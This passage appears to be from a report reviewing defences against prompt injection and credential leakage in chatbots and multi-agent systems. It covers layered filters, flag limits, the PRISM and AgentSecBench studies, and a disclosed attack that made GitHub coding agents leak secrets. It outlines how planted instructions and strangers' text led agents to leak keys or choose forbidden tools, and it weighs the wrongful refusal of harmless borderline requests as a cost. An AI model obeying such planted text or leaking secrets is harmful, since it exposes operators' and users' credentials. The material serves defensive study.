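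The layers therefore caught many different attacks, which is a good reason to combine them. However, the players wrote these prompts against one defence at a time. Someone attacking the whole stack would look for prompts like the 13% that nothing blocked, so the 87% figure probably overstates the protection against such an attacker.

The checker did worse than expected, partly because it used the same model as the chatbot, so the same attacks tended to work on both. Pfister and colleagues also put more work into the long system prompt than into the checker, and they warn against using their results to rank the types of defence.

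### What the combination cost users

To measure how the defences affected legitimate users, Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary requests and wrote 60 borderline ones that looked suspicious but were harmless. One borderline request asked how passkeys differ from passwords.

| Rule for blocking | Attacks blocked | Borderline requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three defences objects | 87% | 62% |
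| All three defences object | 15% | 99% |

Blocking after any objection stopped nearly six times as many attacks, but it also stopped 38% of the borderline requests. The final level wrongly refused a much smaller share of ordinary requests, about 2% with GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini and 11% with GPT-3.5.

An operator can choose between such rules by giving security and convenience a weight:

score = (1 − λ) × share of attacks blocked + λ × share of user requests allowed

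At a λ of 0.5, which counts both equally, blocking when any defence raises a flag scores 0.75, and blocking only when all three do scores 0.57. The best rule found scored 0.79 by blocking on some combinations of flags and not others. At a λ of 0.75, the best rule scored 0.85, compared with 0.68 for blocking on any flag. It did not block when only the word filter raised a flag, which makes sense because the word filter caused most of the false alarms.

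Defences can also make answers worse without blocking them. The long system prompt shortened GPT-4's answers to ordinary requests by about 15% at the median. Shorter answers are not always worse, but this was a side effect of a prompt meant only to protect a password.

Giving the chatbot a narrower job made it harder to attack. Players with GPT-4o-mini solved 1.5 levels on average against the general chatbot, 1.1 against the wizard chatbot and 1.0 against the summariser. This improvement takes little effort for an operator whose chatbot only needs to do one thing.

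### Limiting the number of tries

Most attackers fail several times before they succeed, and the stack can use those failures to stop them. Pfister and colleagues calculated what would happen if the game ended a session after three flagged prompts. The limit would have stopped 75% of the sessions in which the winning prompt got past every defence, because the defences had flagged earlier prompts.

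If each try has a 1% chance of success and the system flags every failure, an attacker limited to three tries succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 63% for 100 tries. Making 100 tries would take about 33 accounts, so the limit's strength depends on how well the operator controls new accounts. Failed attempts that don't trigger a flag also don't count towards the limit.

A limit on flags also affects innocent users. If the defences wrongly flag 2% of a user's prompts, each independently, a three-flag limit will end fewer than 1% of 20-prompt sessions, but at 26% it will end about 92%. These are roughly the false-alarm rates for GPT-4's final level on ordinary and borderline requests, respectively. A three-flag limit could work well for a shop's chatbot but would make an IT help desk, where people often ask about passwords, almost unusable.

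### More agents, more chances to leak

Adding agents to a deployment can undo some of the benefit of layered defences, because each agent that reads a secret could leak it. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a chain of four small open models that acted as planner, researcher, programmer and executor. The agents shared one growing context, so when one of them read a key from a file, the later agents could see it too.

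Without any defence, agents leaked at least one secret in 71.2% of 2,000 synthetic tasks. The leak rate was only slightly higher in tasks that put high pressure on the agents, for example through claims of urgency or authority, than in low-pressure tasks (73.5% versus 70.4%).

Tapwal and colleagues describe how the risk accumulates with the same formula as for repeated tries, with agents in place of tries. If m agents read the secret and agent j repeats it with probability pⱼ, then

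P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

Three agents that each repeat the secret 10% of the time would leak it in 27% of tasks.

The formula assumes that the agents leak independently, so it can overstate the risk when it uses each agent's overall leak rate. If two agents each leak in 10% of tasks, 19% of tasks have a leak when the agents are independent, but only 10% do when they always leak together. Tapwal and colleagues call the assumption conservative because a secret that one agent repeats becomes more likely to appear in the next agent's output, but this dependence produces more copies within the same task, not more tasks with a leak. The basic concern is still sound, since the measured leak rate rose as the chain grew from one agent to four.

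They then tested nine defences, one at a time.

| Defence | Tasks that leaked a secret |
|---|---|
| None | 71.2% |
| Presidio, a filter for personal data | 65.8% |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% |
| A basic guardrail | 63.1% |
| A language-model judge | 63.1% |
| An instruction in the prompt | 49.3% |
| detect-secrets, a secret scanner | 43.3% |
| A classifier that reads finished text | 19.2% |
| A tagger that marks secrets within text | 15.0% |
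| PRISM | 0.0% |

PRISM, the researchers' own defence, monitors each agent as it writes and combines 16 signals into a risk score for every token. One useful signal is that the model's next-token probabilities become unusually concentrated when it copies a key. Other signals detect text shaped like a credential. PRISM masks moderately suspicious tokens and stops the reply when the risk is high, so that the next agent does not receive the secret. It also compares short pieces of the finished text with hashes of known secrets.

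The two main kinds of signal covered some of each other's gaps. In tests on 200 tasks each, signals from the model's word probabilities left at least 5.3% of tasks leaking, and signals from the text left 1.4%. With both kinds, none of the 2,000 tasks leaked. (The paper also gives PRISM a recall of 0.712, which would normally mean that it missed 29% of leaks. That figure equals the share of undefended tasks that leaked, so it appears to be a share of all tasks.)

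The zero result comes from tasks that the researchers wrote in advance. They leave encoded and fragmented leaks to future work, although an adaptive attacker would probably use both. They also did not test combinations of the nine defences, so it is unclear whether a mixture that needs fewer resources could match PRISM.

### Filtering compared with access limits

A defence can leave a secret in the model's context and try to stop it from getting out, or it can keep the secret from the model. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compared these approaches in three simple tests. An attacker tried to plant an instruction in a document, obtain a secret from another customer's records, or make the agent choose a forbidden tool. Each figure below comes from 16 runs, eight on each of two very small Qwen models.

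| Defence | Planted instruction obeyed | Other customer's secret leaked | Forbidden tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.8% | 93.8% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 6.2% | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Access limit on records | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Access limit on tools | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Filter, markers and relevant access limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

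The filter searched for hostile instructions and the names of forbidden tools, so it left the other customer's secret visible every time. Its apparent benefit in that test was one fewer leak, two instead of three. Using markers to tell the model to treat the text as data may have increased leaking, with nine leaks in 16 runs.

The limit on records protected only the records, and the limit on tools only stopped the agent from choosing forbidden tools. The full stack succeeded in all three tests because it covered every route, and it lowered a crude usefulness score only from 0.361 to 0.335. With 16 runs, though, a true failure rate of almost one in five could still produce no observed failures.

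These attackers did not adapt, but the mathematics helps to show what would change if they did. Let q be the share of attacks in which the secret remains visible to the model. Then

risk = q × P(leak | secret visible) + (1 − q) × P(leak | secret removed)

If the secret stays visible in 5% of attacks, and the model leaks it in 40% of those and never otherwise, the risk of a leak is 2%. An attacker who finds better wording might raise the 40% to 100%, but the risk would rise only to 5%, provided that the secret still stayed visible in just 5% of attacks.

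The attacker can also raise q if the defence is a filter that depends on wording, because rewording an attack may get more secrets past the filter. A limit based on who owns a record does not depend on wording, so the attacker would have to find a record listed under the wrong owner or break into an account that has access. A credential broker can give API keys the same protection.

Alpay and Alpay also recommend checking actions after the model proposes them. As with any later layer, an operator would have to measure the check's miss rate on the actions that reach it, including those from attackers trying to evade it.

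### Coding agents on GitHub

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed an attack that made coding agents from three vendors leak credentials on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies the products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The attack got past the safeguards in Copilot's model and prompt, as well as three more that Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* lists: a filter for environment variables, a secret scanner and a network firewall. In all three products, the agent read text from strangers in the same environment that held its tools and secrets. The vendors confirmed the findings and paid bounties. Anthropic removed one tool, Google added warnings to its system prompt, and GitHub called the problem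 a known limitation of its design. None published an advisory, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports, so users of older versions may not have known they were exposed.

The disclosure shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix left the agent with the same tools, and that the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with some changes. Techzine reports that in March, the month before the disclosure, GitHub published plans to narrow access to secrets and control outgoing traffic more strictly. Narrower access would reduce what an agent could leak, even if an attacker found a new way past the filters.

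The same design is common in other GitHub automation. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, which are reusable automation components. It describes two ways a stranger's text can cause harm. The text can influence an agent that has powerful tools, or the agent's answer, which an ordinary script then uses. In the second case, even an agent without tools can pass the attack on to a program with access to credentials, so an operator has to limit what both the agent and the later scripts can reach.
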